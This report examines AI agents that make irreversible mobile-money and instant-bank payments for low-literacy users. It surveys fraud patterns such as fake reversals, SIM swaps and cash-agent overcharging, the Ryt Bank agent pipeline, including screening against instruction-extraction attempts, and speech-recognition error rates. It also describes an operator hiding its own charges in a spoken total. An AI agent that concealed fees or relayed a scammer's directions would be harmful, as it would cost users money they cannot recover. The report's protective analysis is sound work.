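# Designing AI agents that handle irreversible financial actions for low-literacy users

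## What makes a payment irreversible, and which users cannot check it?

An AI agent is software built on a language model that acts on a user's instructions. Some agents now send transfers, pay bills or take out loans when a person speaks or types a request. Many of these payments run over systems that deliver the money within seconds and give the sender no easy way to take it back. Many people who depend on those systems have trouble reading a screen, comparing digits or working out a fee, so they have little chance of catching a mistake before the money is gone.

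In this report, an action is irreversible if the user cannot in practice undo its effect at reasonable cost, whatever the rules allow on paper. A refund procedure with a form, a hotline and a deadline does not help a customer who cannot fill in the form and learns of the error after the deadline. Whether a payment is irreversible therefore depends on both the payment system and the person who made the payment. Computer security research has given this little attention. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents that trade and pay, observes that work on the security of language models often treats finance as one more application and leaves out irreversibility.

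### One transfer, from menu to cash

Mobile money is an electronic account that uses a phone number as its account number and requires no bank account. It began as a way to send small sums home. *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026* (Storchi, 2026), from the mobile operators' association GSMA, counted 2.3 billion registered accounts in 2025. Customers used 593 million of them in a given month and moved more than $2.1 trillion over the year. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 40 percent of adults have a mobile money account, and for 20 percent of adults it is their only financial account.

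A transfer usually starts when the sender hands banknotes to a cash agent, a person or shop that takes in and pays out cash for the provider. The cash agent keeps a stock of electronic money, called the float, and moves the same amount from it into the sender's account. The sender then dials a short code to open a text menu on her phone. The menu uses USSD (Unstructured Supplementary Service Data), a live exchange of short texts between the handset and the network that works on nearly any phone without an internet connection. She selects the option to send money, types the recipient's phone number and the amount, and enters a PIN. The PIN authenticates her, meaning it proves that she is the account holder, but it doesn't confirm that she typed the phone number she intended.

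The provider now lowers one balance, raises the other and sends text receipts. The recipient walks to another cash agent, moves the money into that cash agent's float and leaves with banknotes.

Senders can check something at each step, but the checks are less reliable than they look. Sowon, Luhanga and colleagues (2023) interviewed 72 mobile money users in Kenya and Tanzania between July and September 2022 for *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices*. When asked how they knew a transaction had gone through, 61 mentioned the text receipt and 31 mentioned looking up their balance. But network outages delay the receipts, fraudsters send fake ones, and some users pay a fee for each balance enquiry. People using USSD menus also have to type the recipient's number, while users of American payment apps commonly pick a name from a list. Better phones have not changed this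 much. Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,000 users of digital finance in Kenyan markets for *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Kenya 2025*. Three quarters had a smartphone as their main phone, and most of these smartphone users still preferred USSD menus to apps.

Instant bank systems such as India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) and Brazil's Pix, which the Brazilian central bank runs, follow the same pattern between accounts at different banks. The payer enters a phone number or payment address, or scans a QR code, and approves the payment in an app. The money arrives within seconds at any hour. Like mobile money transfers, these are push payments, which means the payer's side sends the money instead of the recipient drawing it from the payer's account. The recipient can send the money onward as soon as it arrives, without visiting a cash agent.

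### How far the money has gone

Irreversibility comes in degrees, and the degree changes as the money moves.

Until the sender approves it, a payment is only a draft that records the recipient, account, amount and purpose. The sender can change it for free and without anyone else's consent. After approval, the money stays in the recipient's account for a while, and the provider could in principle return it. M-PESA, the dominant service in Kenya, has a menu option for reversing a transfer within 25 seconds. Sowon and colleagues found that after those 25 seconds, success depended on the recipient's honesty and cooperation. One respondent waited seven days for a successful reversal.

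If the unintended recipient has already withdrawn the money as cash, the provider has no balance left to return. If the recipient has sent it on electronically, the money is still in an account somewhere, and an investigator could trace it, but the sender cannot. To recover it, several companies would have to act before the next transfer, possibly against an account holder who did nothing wrong. The difference between the two cases therefore matters little to the sender.

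An unwanted loan puts money in the user's own account, so nothing seems to have been lost, but the user now owes a debt. Mobile money loans are small, and Storchi notes that repayment is typically due within a month or even a few weeks. Paying the money straight back does not reliably cancel the cost. Of the borrowers in the Kenyan survey who had repaid their last mobile loan early, only 36 percent reported that this reduced their fees or interest.

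The same mistaken payment on the same system can be reversible for one user and irreversible for another, depending on how far the money has moved by the time each learns of the mistake. A user who reads the receipt and sees a stranger's name can act within M-PESA's 25-second window, while a user who cannot read it may not find out until that evening, when the intended recipient phones.

With card payments, the sender's slowness does less damage. The shop's bank requests the money from the cardholder's bank, and the shop accepts cards under a contract that obliges it to answer disputes. If the cardholder reports that the goods never came, or that somebody else used the card, her bank can take the money back through the card network, often weeks later, and the shop's bank has to recover it from the shop. Some disputes fail, and the rules vary by country and type of card. A transfer to a mistyped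 phone number, however, goes to a private person who has no such contract and no bank that answers for them. Sowon and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that mobile money contracts seldom protect users against losses.

### Five difficulties under one name

UNESCO counts people aged 15 or older as literate if they can read and write, with understanding, a short, simple statement about their everyday life. Our World in Data's *Literacy rates among adults* (2025) reproduces that definition, which generally also includes simple arithmetic. By this kind of measure, 739 million adults and young people lacked basic literacy in 2024, two-thirds of them women, according to *Advancing inclusive education in a digital world*, a page from the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs. Adult literacy had risen from 86 percent in 2015 to 88 percent. UNDP's *The words that change lives* (2026)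 still gave the 739 million figure in September 2026.

These numbers probably understate how many people cannot check a payment. A person who can write "I sell tomatoes" passes the test but may still be unable to match a ten-digit phone number against one on a scrap of paper, let alone follow the terms of a loan. Rich countries have the problem too. *Adult Literacy Is Mysteriously Declining Across Many High-Income Countries* (Das, Dhuldhoya and Sager, 2026) puts the share of American adults who are functionally illiterate, meaning that they struggle with routine written tasks such as forms, at 28 percent, up from 18 percent just over a decade ago. Most of these people can read something.

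None of these sources gives the number of people who use mobile money but cannot check a transfer. Where the two groups live suggests a large overlap. According to UN DESA, most illiterate adults live in Sub-Saharan Africa and in Central and Southern Asia. Sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia also have about three quarters of the mobile money accounts used monthly, according to Storchi's regional figures.

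"Low literacy" also covers several difficulties that affect payments differently. Here, a low-literacy user is someone with at least one of the following difficulties, severe enough to hinder checking a payment.

| Difficulty with | Check that fails | What can slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Recognising the recipient's name on a screen or receipt | A transfer to a stranger |
| Numbers | Comparing the digits of a phone number or an amount | Two swapped digits, or 50,000 for 5,000 |
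| Financial concepts | Judging whether a fee or loan charge is reasonable | An expensive loan that looks cheap |
| The device | Finding the balance or the transaction history | A payment that failed, or went out twice |
| The service's language | Following a legal notice | A deadline for complaints, or consent to a debt |

The reading difficulty is the easiest to underrate, because so much depends on text receipts. In the World Bank's 2025 Global Findex survey, 20.6 percent of the 64,663 people with a recorded answer said they had never read a text message on a mobile phone (World Bank, *Read a text message (con14)*, 2025). This is a raw share of respondents, not a population estimate, and some of the people who had never read a message may never have received one.

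People who struggle with numbers on a screen may still handle money well. A trader may give correct change all day by handling notes and adding aloud, but neither skill helps much with a row of digits with no separators. Understanding financial concepts is a separate skill. Blackmon and colleagues asked respondents four questions, on risk diversification, inflation, numeracy and compound interest, and 29 percent got at least three right, a low score for a sample in which 78 percent had some secondary education. Providers share the blame for bad judgements about price, because users can't judge a fee they don't yet know. Only 46 percent of respondents often or always learned the price before a transaction, and most found it out at the cash agent's premises or from the receipt afterwards.

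Some of the users whom Sowon and colleagues interviewed could not navigate the menu to see their balance, so they withdrew everything and counted the notes to check that they matched the amount the sender had promised. This method is sound, but it means carrying the whole sum home in cash.

People who read well in one language or script can still be unable to check a payment shown in another. A woman who reads Bengali fluently may understand nothing in an English menu or notice.

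These difficulties need different remedies. Speaking the recipient's name aloud helps a user who cannot read it, and translation helps one who reads another language, but neither helps a user decide whether a loan at 9 percent a month is a good deal. An AI agent that works by voice removes much of the difficulty with reading and menus, but it could easily leave the difficulty with numbers and finance unchanged, or make it worse by taking the figures off the screen.

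### The helpers people already use

Most of these users do not use the menu alone. One in three of the Kenyan respondents who used a PIN or password told Blackmon and colleagues that someone else knew it, usually a spouse or someone else in the household. Ninety-five percent had used a cash agent, who in practice does much more than exchange cash for electronic money.

The interviews by Sowon and colleagues give the closest view of this help. They spoke to 36 people in each country, including men and women from towns and the countryside. Their counts show which practices exist, but not how common they are among all users. Of the 72 people interviewed, 58 preferred to go back to particular cash agents, and 47 gave trust as a reason. Some customers give the cash agent the cash and the recipient's number, and the agent sends the money straight to the recipient's account, which saves the customer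 a transfer fee. It also leaves the cash agent to deal with any typing error, which matters to people who have seen how hard a reversal is. Nearly 40 respondents had left money with a cash agent to send later, and 15 described a cash agent helping them undo a mistaken transfer.

Customers have also found ways to check the helper. One Tanzanian respondent never mentions the recipient's name and waits for the cash agent to read it off the screen. A correct name confirms that the number was correct. Eighteen of the Tanzanians phoned the recipient to ask whether the money had arrived. Customers can do both checks without reading, using a source that the helper does not control.

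Relying on a cash agent's help also carries risks. When a cash agent sends the money directly, the notifications go to the cash agent's phone, and the customer has no proof of the payment if something goes wrong. Some cash agents add their own fees. One respondent paid an extra 500 Tanzanian shillings on such occasions, because refusing would have meant no help next time. Customers also leave their names, phone numbers and identity numbers on pieces of paper. Some worry that a cash agent who knows the size of a withdrawal could tip off a robber, so they travel to a distant shop or split the sum. Sowon and colleagues report no direct evidence of cash agents passing personal data to outsiders, so the risks of leaked data and robbery are based on users' fears.

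An AI agent would do much of the same work: hearing the request, finding the number, entering it and reporting the result. It can work at any hour, keep a record of every request and charge everyone the same fee, and the user doesn't have to let a neighbour know how much money she has. But like the cash agent, it is an intermediary between the user and her account.

An AI agent lacks most of what the respondents gave as grounds for trust. "I know where to find them," one Kenyan said of a favoured cash agent, meaning at home as well as at work. Twelve people cited an easier way to report a mistake and have it put right. Software has no shop to go back to and no local reputation to lose. A fault in an AI agent can also affect every user who has it, whereas a cash agent's bad transfer affects one customer.

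The withheld-name trick also stops working unless somebody builds it in. It depends on the provider's register, which links each phone number to a registered name. Suppose a user's contact list has an old number for her brother that the phone company has since given to someone else. An AI agent that reads back its own draft will say the payment is going to her brother. That will sound right to her, and only the registered name would reveal the error.

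### The trader and her sister

Suppose a market trader in Kenya who reads little tells the AI agent on her phone, in Swahili, to send 5,000 shillings to her sister. She counts cash quickly, knows her PIN by the position of the keys and recognises a handful of written names. The payment is about 38 dollars at the exchange rate in the Kenyan survey. That is a substantial sum, since four in five of the respondents there would have found it difficult to raise 100 dollars within a month in an emergency.

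The AI agent has to determine from that one sentence the recipient, the phone number, the amount and a fee she has not mentioned. She can listen to the draft payment but cannot read it. If the number is wrong, she will get a receipt with a stranger's name on it within seconds, but she will go on serving customers and learn of the mistake only that evening, when her sister calls to ask where the money is.

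## How do people lose money on mobile payment systems today?

Mistakes like the trader's are common. In the Kenyan survey, 80 percent of the people who used payment services had at some time sent money to a wrong number. But users also lose money to people who set out to take it, and an AI agent that handles their payments will have to deal with the same schemes.

Most of these schemes rely on tricking people rather than breaking into systems. Women's World Banking's *Socially Engineered Financial Fraud and Scams Policy Brief* (2026) quotes Interpol's definition of this social engineering fraud, in which criminals exploit a person's trust to get money directly or to get confidential information for a later crime. If the victim approves the transfer herself, it is authorised payment fraud. Authentication does not stop it because the payment comes from the right phone with the right PIN.

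### Persuading the account holder to pay

Scammers in Kenya most often claim that a payment needs reversing. The same is true in Uganda, according to *Financial Consumer Protection Survey (FCPS) Uganda 2025* (Blackmon, Hochhalter and colleagues, 2025). The victim gets a text that looks like a receipt for a payment of, say, 2,850 shillings from a stranger. The supposed sender then phones, apologises for the mistake and asks her to send the money back. She believes her balance has gone up, so she thinks returning the money will cost her nothing, but no payment came in and she sends her own money.

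Some fraudsters send a real payment, get the money back from the victim, and then also ask the provider to reverse the original transfer, so the victim repays the money twice. *Easy Come, Easy Go* (Doğan, Gilbert and Kotut, 2025) explains that M-PESA's accounts for small businesses block reversals for this reason.

Doğan and colleagues collected accounts of 89 scams from 73 Kenyans in a 2023 online survey. Imitations of M-PESA messages were the largest group, with 32 reports. Some of the fake receipts gave the new balance as "locked", presumably because the fraudster didn't know it. Respondents mostly caught scams by looking at the sender's number, and 11 mentioned checking their balance. Checking the number takes some reading, and fraudsters sometimes fake an official one, so the balance is the better test for a low-literacy user who can access it. She can also refuse to send money back,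 since an honest sender can ask the provider for a reversal. One respondent told callers to do that.

Other callers pose as the provider's staff. They tell the victim that there is a problem with her account and that she must act at once to keep it. Believing them, she reads out her PIN or a code that has just arrived by text, or follows their directions through a menu and ends up approving a transfer. Around 40 percent of the Kenyan respondents said they had recognised a scam because the caller mentioned an unfamiliar transaction or rang from an ordinary number. A user who always needs somebody to talk her through the menu has fewer warning signs to notice, since she normally uses it by following a stranger's directions.

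Fake prizes and loans exploit hope instead of fear. The victim hears that she has won a draw or qualifies for a cheap loan, and sends a small "fee" to release a much larger payment that never arrives. Doğan and colleagues counted 19 reports of fake prizes and 13 of fake loans, and some of the loan messages used the names of real products, such as M-PESA's overdraft. In Uganda, offers of free money were almost as common a pretext as false reversals.

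The scam messages that most resemble the trader's ordinary business seem to come from family. In nine reports the pretext was schooling. In a typical text, the scammer claims that a child at boarding school needs a calculator for tomorrow's exam and asks the mother to send 1,950 shillings to "the teacher". In two other reports, someone posing as the landlord gave a new account number for the rent. One tenant almost paid, but first rang the number and found it switched off. Another respondent tested a supposed acquaintance by asking for his home name, a traditional name used in the community. Both checks work by voice and require no reading.

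A user who falls for the school message will tell her AI agent to send 1,950 shillings to the teacher's number. Even if the agent hears her correctly, finds the right number and gets her sincere confirmation, the money will still go to a thief. Teaching users to spot the signs is also hard. *Navigating the Rise in Non-Institutional Digital Fraud* (Byrne, Putman and colleagues, 2024) reports that up to 25 minutes of training raised the confidence of small-business owners in Nigeria but did not detectably improve their ability to tell real messages from fraudulent ones.

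### Using the account without the account holder

In a SIM swap, the victim does nothing. A fraudster persuades or bribes someone at the phone company to move her number to a new SIM, the card that links a handset to a phone number, and her own phone loses its signal. She will probably blame the network, which is reasonable because 74 percent of the Ugandan respondents had trouble with poor network quality over the year. Meanwhile, her calls and text codes go to the fraudster's handset. With those codes, and often a PIN from an earlier call, the fraudster can empty the account.

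To get the number back, the victim has to convince the phone company that it is hers, which must be harder if her SIM card is registered in another person's name. Blackmon and colleagues found that 10 percent of Kenyan respondents and 36 percent of Ugandan respondents used such a card. In Uganda, the share was up from 28 percent in 2021, and the practice was more common among people with less education.

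A relative who knows the account holder's PIN can take her money without tricking her or taking over her SIM card, and she finds out only when she next tries to pay. In both Uganda and Kenya, roughly a third of respondents with a PIN or password shared it. The two figures are not quite comparable, because a programming error in the Ugandan survey restricted the question to people who knew how to change their PIN or password. Almost 40 percent of respondents in Uganda had no PIN or password on their phone to protect their accounts, compared with 16 percent in Kenya.

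Most sharing is probably harmless, and it may be the only way for a user who cannot work the menu to use the service. But 4 percent of the Ugandan respondents said that a spouse or household decision maker had entered their account without permission, and 3 percent said that such a person had taken out a loan in their name. The true shares may be higher, because people may be reluctant to accuse a husband in front of an interviewer in a market. A spoken warning from an AI agent may not protect these users, because on a shared phone the relative may be the first to hear it.

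### How many people lose money, and how much

Both surveys come from Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation, and use the same design. Interviewers stood in markets and approached adults who had used mobile money, mobile banking or a cash agent in the past year. They stopped at 25 interviews per market and about 1,000 per country, half with women. Half the interviews took place in two big cities and half in two thinly populated rural districts. These even splits make it easy to compare groups, but the sample does not represent all users in either country. Only a quarter of Kenya's users live in cities, and the share is smaller in Uganda.

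| | Kenya | Uganda |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud attempt in the past 12 months | 70% | 61% |
| The same question in 2021 | 69% | 49% |
| Lost money to fraud in the past 12 months | 14% | 9% |
| Ever lost money to fraud | 36% | 22% |
| Median loss, last time | $19 | $22 |
| At least some secondary education | 78% | 69% |

In each country, far more people were targeted than lost money. The typical loss of nineteen dollars was small in absolute terms, half of what the trader was sending to her sister. In Uganda, however, the median loss was 23 percent of a median household's monthly income in the survey regions.

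Some victims also lost much more than the median. Blackmon and colleagues put the average loss over the whole Kenyan sample, including everyone who lost nothing, at $9.08 a year. If 14 percent of respondents bore all of it, each lost about $65 on average, more than three times the median. Multiplying $9.08 by Kenya's 30.8 million users gives a national loss of roughly $280 million a year. That total is uncertain because it treats shoppers in selected markets as typical of the country, and Byrne and colleagues point to earlier work showing that a few very large answers can drive survey estimates of fraud losses. The skew still matters for the design of an AI agent, because a safeguard that stops only the largest frauds could prevent much of the loss while leaving most victims unprotected.

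#### Lower figures from Findex

The World Bank's *The Global Findex Database 2025* (2025) gives much lower figures. Its interviewers asked whether people had received a call or text in the past year "from someone you didn't know asking you to send money". CGAP, a research group on financial inclusion, reports in its article *Findex 2025* that by this measure nearly one in five phone owners worldwide had encountered a scam, and that in Sub-Saharan Africa nearly 30 percent had and 2 percent lost money. In Kenya, 49 percent of phone owners received such a call or message and 2 percent sent money, according to Kinyanjui's *Nearly half of Kenyans targeted by mobile phone scams*.

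Findex found that 2 percent of Kenyans lost money in a year, while market surveys by Innovations for Poverty Action found 14 percent. The surveys used different questions and samples. Innovations for Poverty Action counted any attempt to trick a respondent into approving a transaction or giving away financial information. The Findex question leaves out callers who want only a PIN, and a respondent could easily answer no if the message appeared to come from her son. Findex also covers phone owners who seldom or never use mobile money, while the market surveys covered only active users and drew half of them from cities, where more people reported losses. CGAP's surveys of digital finance users fall in between, with 8 percent losing money to fraud in Senegal and 5 percent in Côte d'Ivoire.

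An AI agent for payments would serve active users, so the market surveys are probably the better guide to what it will face. The Findex results are more useful for comparing countries, which differ widely. In Ghana, nearly 8 percent of phone users received a scam message or call and sent money, according to MyJoyOnline's report on the same Findex data.

#### What low-literacy users leave out

None of these figures is for low-literacy users alone, and the surveys may miss many of their losses. Most respondents in both market surveys had been to secondary school. In Uganda, better-educated, richer and more financially literate people reported more fraud attempts, and better-educated people also reported more losses. In Kenya, reported attempts did not differ significantly by education.

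One explanation is that fraudsters target people with money. Another is that less-educated people report less of the fraud they experience. A person who cannot read a fraudulent text may not know that she received one. A person who paid a "registration fee" for a loan may think the lender turned her down. The surveys cannot distinguish between these explanations, and both may be true.

Shame could lower the figures further. Of the people who had lost money to fraud, 67 percent in Kenya and 70 percent in Uganda felt embarrassed or ashamed. Accion's *Empowering women against digital fraud* adds that women who make mistakes with digital services can be judged harshly and have their access restricted by their families. A woman in that position has good reason to hide a loss from an interviewer as well as from her husband.

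It would therefore be a mistake to conclude from the Ugandan figures that less-educated users need less protection.

### When the helper is the one who takes the money

A cash agent can overcharge a customer just by quoting a price above the official tariff, because the customer may believe it is the official price and pay it. The provider sets the tariff and forbids cash agents to change it, but that protects only customers who know the tariff or can look it up.

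Asking customers about overcharging gives unreliable answers. In the Ugandan survey, 8 percent said they had paid an extra fee in their last transaction with a cash agent, and in Kenya almost nobody said so. But researchers who posed as customers in Uganda heard the fee stated aloud on only 4 percent of visits to cash agents and saw a price list on 58 percent. Blackmon and colleagues take this as a sign that their survey respondents overestimated how often cash agents disclose prices.

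For *Misconduct and Reputation under Imperfect Information*, Annan (2023) trained local residents in 130 localities in eastern Ghana, most of them villages, to make real transactions with cash agents. The residents were given cash and a short script, and their transactions covered twelve types of deposit, withdrawal and account opening. After each visit, they recorded the charge on a tablet, out of the cash agent's sight, and Annan compared it with the official tariff. Cash agents overcharged on 22 percent of the transactions, by an average of 3.30 cedis, or 82 percent of the official charge.

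Most of the overcharging happened in over-the-counter transactions, which involve little automation and little active checking by the customer. Cash agents also knew prices far better than their customers did. In a test on two sample transactions, the median customer gave the right charge 42 percent of the time and the median cash agent 80 percent.

Annan then randomly assigned the localities to four groups. Customers in the first group learned the official charges for common transactions. Those in the second received a free phone number for reporting overcharging. The third group got both, and the fourth got neither. Field staff visited three times over two months. In every treated locality, they also gave the cash agent the same information and said that customers had it.

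In new test purchases at the follow-up, the rate of overcharging was 21 percentage points (72 percent) lower in the treated localities than in the untreated ones. The published version, Annan (2025), reports the same result. The full cost of a typical transaction, including the overcharge, fell from about 1.7 to 1.1 percent of its value. Customers used mobile money more. Cash agents in the treated localities who had not taken part cut their overcharging by about as much as those who had.

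It is less clear which part of the intervention reduced overcharging. The phone number alone reduced it at least as much as the price information alone, although the differences between the programmes were too small to be sure of. The field staff also always informed the cash agents, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if only the customers had been told the prices. Annan interprets the reduction as a sign that cash agents feared for their reputation once they expected customers to notice overcharging. If that is right, giving customers a price list helps partly because the cash agents know they have it.

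Annan also concludes that customers exaggerate the problem, because 59 percent believed that a cash agent had overcharged them, while agents overcharged in 22 percent of the test purchases. This comparison is weak because the first figure is a share of customers and the second is a share of transactions. If each transaction carries a 22 percent chance of an overcharge, a customer who makes four has a 63 percent chance of being overcharged at least once, so many of the 59 percent may have been right.

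In a second experiment, *Gender and Financial Misconduct* (Annan, 2022) matched customers with cash agents at random, so that customers could not choose someone they trusted. Cash agents overcharged on 27 percent of transactions, and women were 41 to 55 percent more likely to be overcharged than similar men. In follow-up surveys, cash agents said they considered women less informed about finances. This fits the idea that they overcharged the customers they thought least likely to notice, though the gap was also wider where women had less power generally.

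Competition also helped. VoxDev's *Mobile money in Ghana* (2025) summarises a third study, in which a provider placed new cash agents in randomly chosen villages and the existing agents there overcharged less. New agents who also sold goods such as rice were more honest than the others, probably because a bad reputation would hurt both their businesses.

A helper can exploit whatever the customer cannot check, and so can the company that operates an AI agent. It could add its own charge to the provider's fee, send the payment by a more expensive route, or steer the user to a lender that pays it a commission, and a user who hears only the total could not tell. The operator also has no local reputation to protect, as Ghana's cash agents did. The payment provider might not step in either. When Annan asked 29 managers to predict the effect of the information programmes, most expected none.

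An AI agent's records would help here if the operator had to hand them over, because an outsider could then compare the recorded fees with the official tariff.

### Where an AI agent enters each pattern

An AI agent could interrupt each of these patterns at a specific point, but the convenience that helps honest users can also speed up losses.

| Pattern | Where an AI agent could stop it | How an AI agent could make it worse |
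|---|---|---|
| "I sent you money by mistake" | Before the refund, by looking for the incoming payment in the provider's own records | Reading the fake receipt aloud as though the money had arrived |
| Caller posing as the provider | When the caller's directions turn into a transfer, by asking who wants the payment and why | Carrying out the caller's directions as the user repeats them, faster than she could work the menu |
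| Fake prize or loan | When the user asks to pay a fee in order to receive money | Treating the fee as an ordinary bill |
| Message from a supposed relative | Before a payment to a new number, by suggesting a call to the relative's old one | Saving the new number under the relative's name, so that later payments look familiar |
| SIM swap | When the phone number appears on a new SIM card, by suspending payments | Accepting control of the number as proof of identity |
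| Relative who knows the PIN | After an unusual transfer or loan, by alerting the account holder where the relative cannot hear | Letting anyone with the phone and the PIN pay or borrow just by speaking |
| Overcharging | Before the user pays, by stating the official fee separately from every other charge | Hiding the operator's own charge inside a single spoken total |

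## How does an AI agent turn a spoken request into a transfer, and where does it go wrong?

None of these protections helps if the AI agent has misunderstood the request. When the trader asks in Swahili to send 5,000 shillings to her sister, the agent has to turn her words into a record with one account and one amount. A human cash agent who was unsure would ask her, but software can ask only if one of its components flags the request as unclear.

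The most detailed description of such a system is *Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025), which covers the AI agent of Ryt Bank, a licensed digital bank in Malaysia. Customers can transfer money by writing to the agent in ordinary language. The paper's authors include people from the bank and from the laboratory that developed the agent.

### From message to payment at Ryt Bank

In an ordinary banking app, a transfer takes five to eight screens and 30 to 45 seconds. Ryt Bank replaces the screens with a conversation. Each message passes through several components in a fixed order, all running on one in-house language model with a small add-on for each task.

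Input screening comes first and blocks attempts to extract the agent's instructions, requests for private data and messages about crime, among other things. The trader's request would pass. A request from someone a fraudster has persuaded to pay would probably pass too, because her words look just as ordinary.

Intent classification then sorts the message into one of six categories: a payment, a question about past transactions, a question about the account, a request for spending analysis, a general question about the bank, or chat. The developers trained this component on about 100,000 anonymised examples full of typing errors and mixed languages, so that it recognises "tsfr 200 to bank acc" as a payment. Mistaking a payment for a question only wastes time. It is worse to read "did I pay my sister?" as "pay my sister", because the agent then starts drafting a payment the user didn't request.

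Once the message counts as a payment, the model extracts five fields:

- the recipient's name
- the recipient's bank
- the account number, or a phone or identity number that stands in for it
- the amount
- the reference, or purpose

The developers instruct the model to leave a field empty if the information is missing or ambiguous, and to ask the customer for it. The exception is the purpose field, where the model writes "Funds Transfer" if the customer gives no purpose, so the agent can complete a payment without learning what it is for.

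Next, a schema check tests whether the fields have the right form. The amount must be above zero and the bank must exist. This catches a blank or an impossible value, but not 50,000 in place of 5,000. The bank's systems then check the balance, the transaction limits and the rules against money laundering. They would stop the larger sum only if the customer didn't have it or wasn't allowed to send it.

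Finally, the customer sees a summary and chooses to approve, decline or edit it. Malaysian rules require a second authentication factor, such as a fingerprint or password, for a transfer to another person if the transfer or the day's total exceeds 250 ringgit. For payments to merchants, the limit applies to each payment separately, so a customer could make several payments of 249 ringgit in a day with one confirmation each. Like the trader's PIN, the second factor shows who is approving the payment but not whether the customer understood it.

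### What the bank's figures cover

Chua, Tan and colleagues tested the system on 2,000 conversations that a language model drafted and banking experts corrected. Some included up to ten earlier exchanges. The researchers compared the bank's model with two from OpenAI and two from Google on accuracy, speed, cost, safety and language. They reported the results only on a scale from 0 to 1, so readers can see how the models rank but not how many transfers had a wrong field.

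In live use, the agent had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. Fewer than 1.5 percent of cases in the production logs contained a hallucination, meaning output with no basis in what the customer or the bank had supplied. Most of these were wrong answers to general questions. The bank tolerates a rate of up to 0.5 percent for transfers and bill payments, but the paper gives no measured rate for those transactions alone.

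At the 0.5 percent ceiling, 80,000 transactions a month would produce 400 faulty drafts. This assumes that every transaction starts as a conversation with the agent and that each hallucination spoils one draft, and it counts drafts before the customer can correct them. The true number may be far lower, since Chua, Tan and colleagues call such cases rare in payments. At the ceiling rate, a trader who paid three suppliers a day would get a faulty draft about every 67 days.

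According to the paper, the schema check, the screening and the customer's confirmation keep these errors out of completed payments. Only the confirmation can catch a plausible amount going to a plausible but wrong recipient, and the evaluation does not measure whether customers notice a wrong draft. The evaluation also leaves out speech. The system described takes typed messages and pictures and is tuned mainly for Malay, English and Chinese, and the paper notes that less tech-savvy customers may prefer forms. A low-literacy user would need an additional component to turn her speech into text before the other components could process it.

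### Voice notes and photographs in Brazil

Brazilian companies already offer voice payments to millions of people, mostly inside WhatsApp. More than 90 percent of Brazilians use the app, according to Bloomberg Law's *WhatsApp, Generative AI Propel Brazil Into the Future of Finance* (2025), which names PicPay, Itaú and Nubank among the first firms to let customers send money in a chat.

Nubank, a digital bank, lets customers request Pix transfers on WhatsApp by sending a voice note, a short text or an image showing the recipient and the amount. Customers need the bank's app only once, to activate the service. Nubank (2024) reported at launch that two million customers had tested the WhatsApp service. During testing, Nubank limited payments to 200 reais each and 2,000 reais a day.

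A cap of that size still allows most everyday payments. Banco Central do Brasil's *Relatório de Gestão do Pix* (2025) reports nearly 80 billion Pix transactions in 2025, and 79 percent of those between private individuals were below 200 reais.

PicPay, a payments company, launched its assistant in November 2024. According to PYMNTS's *Brazil's PicPay Begins Offering Instant Payments via Meta and Microsoft*, the assistant can find a Pix key, the phone number or other identifier that stands for an account, in a long conversation, a voice message or a photo of a restaurant's price list. At that time, the customer still completed the payment in PicPay's app with a fingerprint or face scan. PYMNTS's *PicPay Revenues Jump 85% as Financial Services Portfolio Expands* reports that more than 10 million users were making Pix payments through WhatsApp by March 2026, and that an executive described the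 goal as making every product that can work without the app available where the customer already is. This is convenient for people who find apps difficult, but it removes the screen where those who can read it would most easily have seen an error.

Jota, a WhatsApp service for small businesses, including informal workers, is closer to the trader's situation. It can pay one or several contacts from an automatic list of favourites, according to E-Commerce Update's *Brazilian entrepreneurs gain financial assistant through WhatsApp with artificial intelligence*. One customer praised it because they could pay just by forwarding a message or sending a voice note. On its own site, *Seu agente de inteligência artificial que resolve sua vida financeira*, Jota also offers to pay a bill from a photo or PDF and to connect the customer's accounts at other banks. Magie, another WhatsApp service, had passed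 a million users by August 2026 and was supplying its technology to banks, according to Machado da Costa (2026), in *O 'banco do WhatsApp' quer chegar a 10 milhões de usuários*.

These are the companies' own figures, and they count customers and payments. None of them measures the share of voice notes that produced a wrong draft.

The evidence from Africa and India covers components more than whole services. India's UPI lets payers approve some payments in advance, but recent studies from both regions mainly test whether software can understand the request at all. *WolBanking77* (2025) built a banking dataset in Wolof, a language of Senegal. After training on four hours of speech, the best of three recognition models got only 0.59 percent of words wrong. Working out what the customer wanted was harder. On the full dataset, the better of two small language models scored 0.55 for classifying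 the request, where 1 would be perfect.

The Wolof result suggests that a system can learn a narrow set of banking phrases with few resources. It is weaker evidence that the system would understand a stranger talking over market noise, and the larger tests of speech recognition are much less encouraging.

### What the software hears

Speech recognition errors are usually measured by the word error rate, which is the number of words a system replaces, drops or inserts, divided by the number of words the person spoke. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) measured this rate for 19 systems on African-accented English, including recordings of people reading names, numbers and commands such as an order to transfer 500 dollars.

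| System | Names | Commands | Numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intron Sahara V2 | 12.4% | 7.9% | 4.3% |
| AWS Transcribe | 60.1% | 27.6% | 20.2% |
| Azure Speech Recognition | 67.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o Transcribe | 67.4% | 46.7% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% | 36.9% | 16.4% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 73.1% | 31.6% | 18.1% |

Intron Health, where the authors work, makes Sahara and also assembled these recordings, so the size of Sahara's lead needs an outside check. The general-purpose systems' weakness on names is harder to dismiss, because all of them got at least 60 percent of the words wrong. The recipient's name is the part of a payment request that nobody can guess from context.

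Most systems also produced words from recordings in which nobody was speaking, so a payment agent listening at a busy market stall could register an order that nobody gave. The older version of Sahara made fewer errors on commands than its successor, 1.8 percent against 7.9 percent. An update that improves a system overall can still make it worse at recognizing the commands a payment service relies on.

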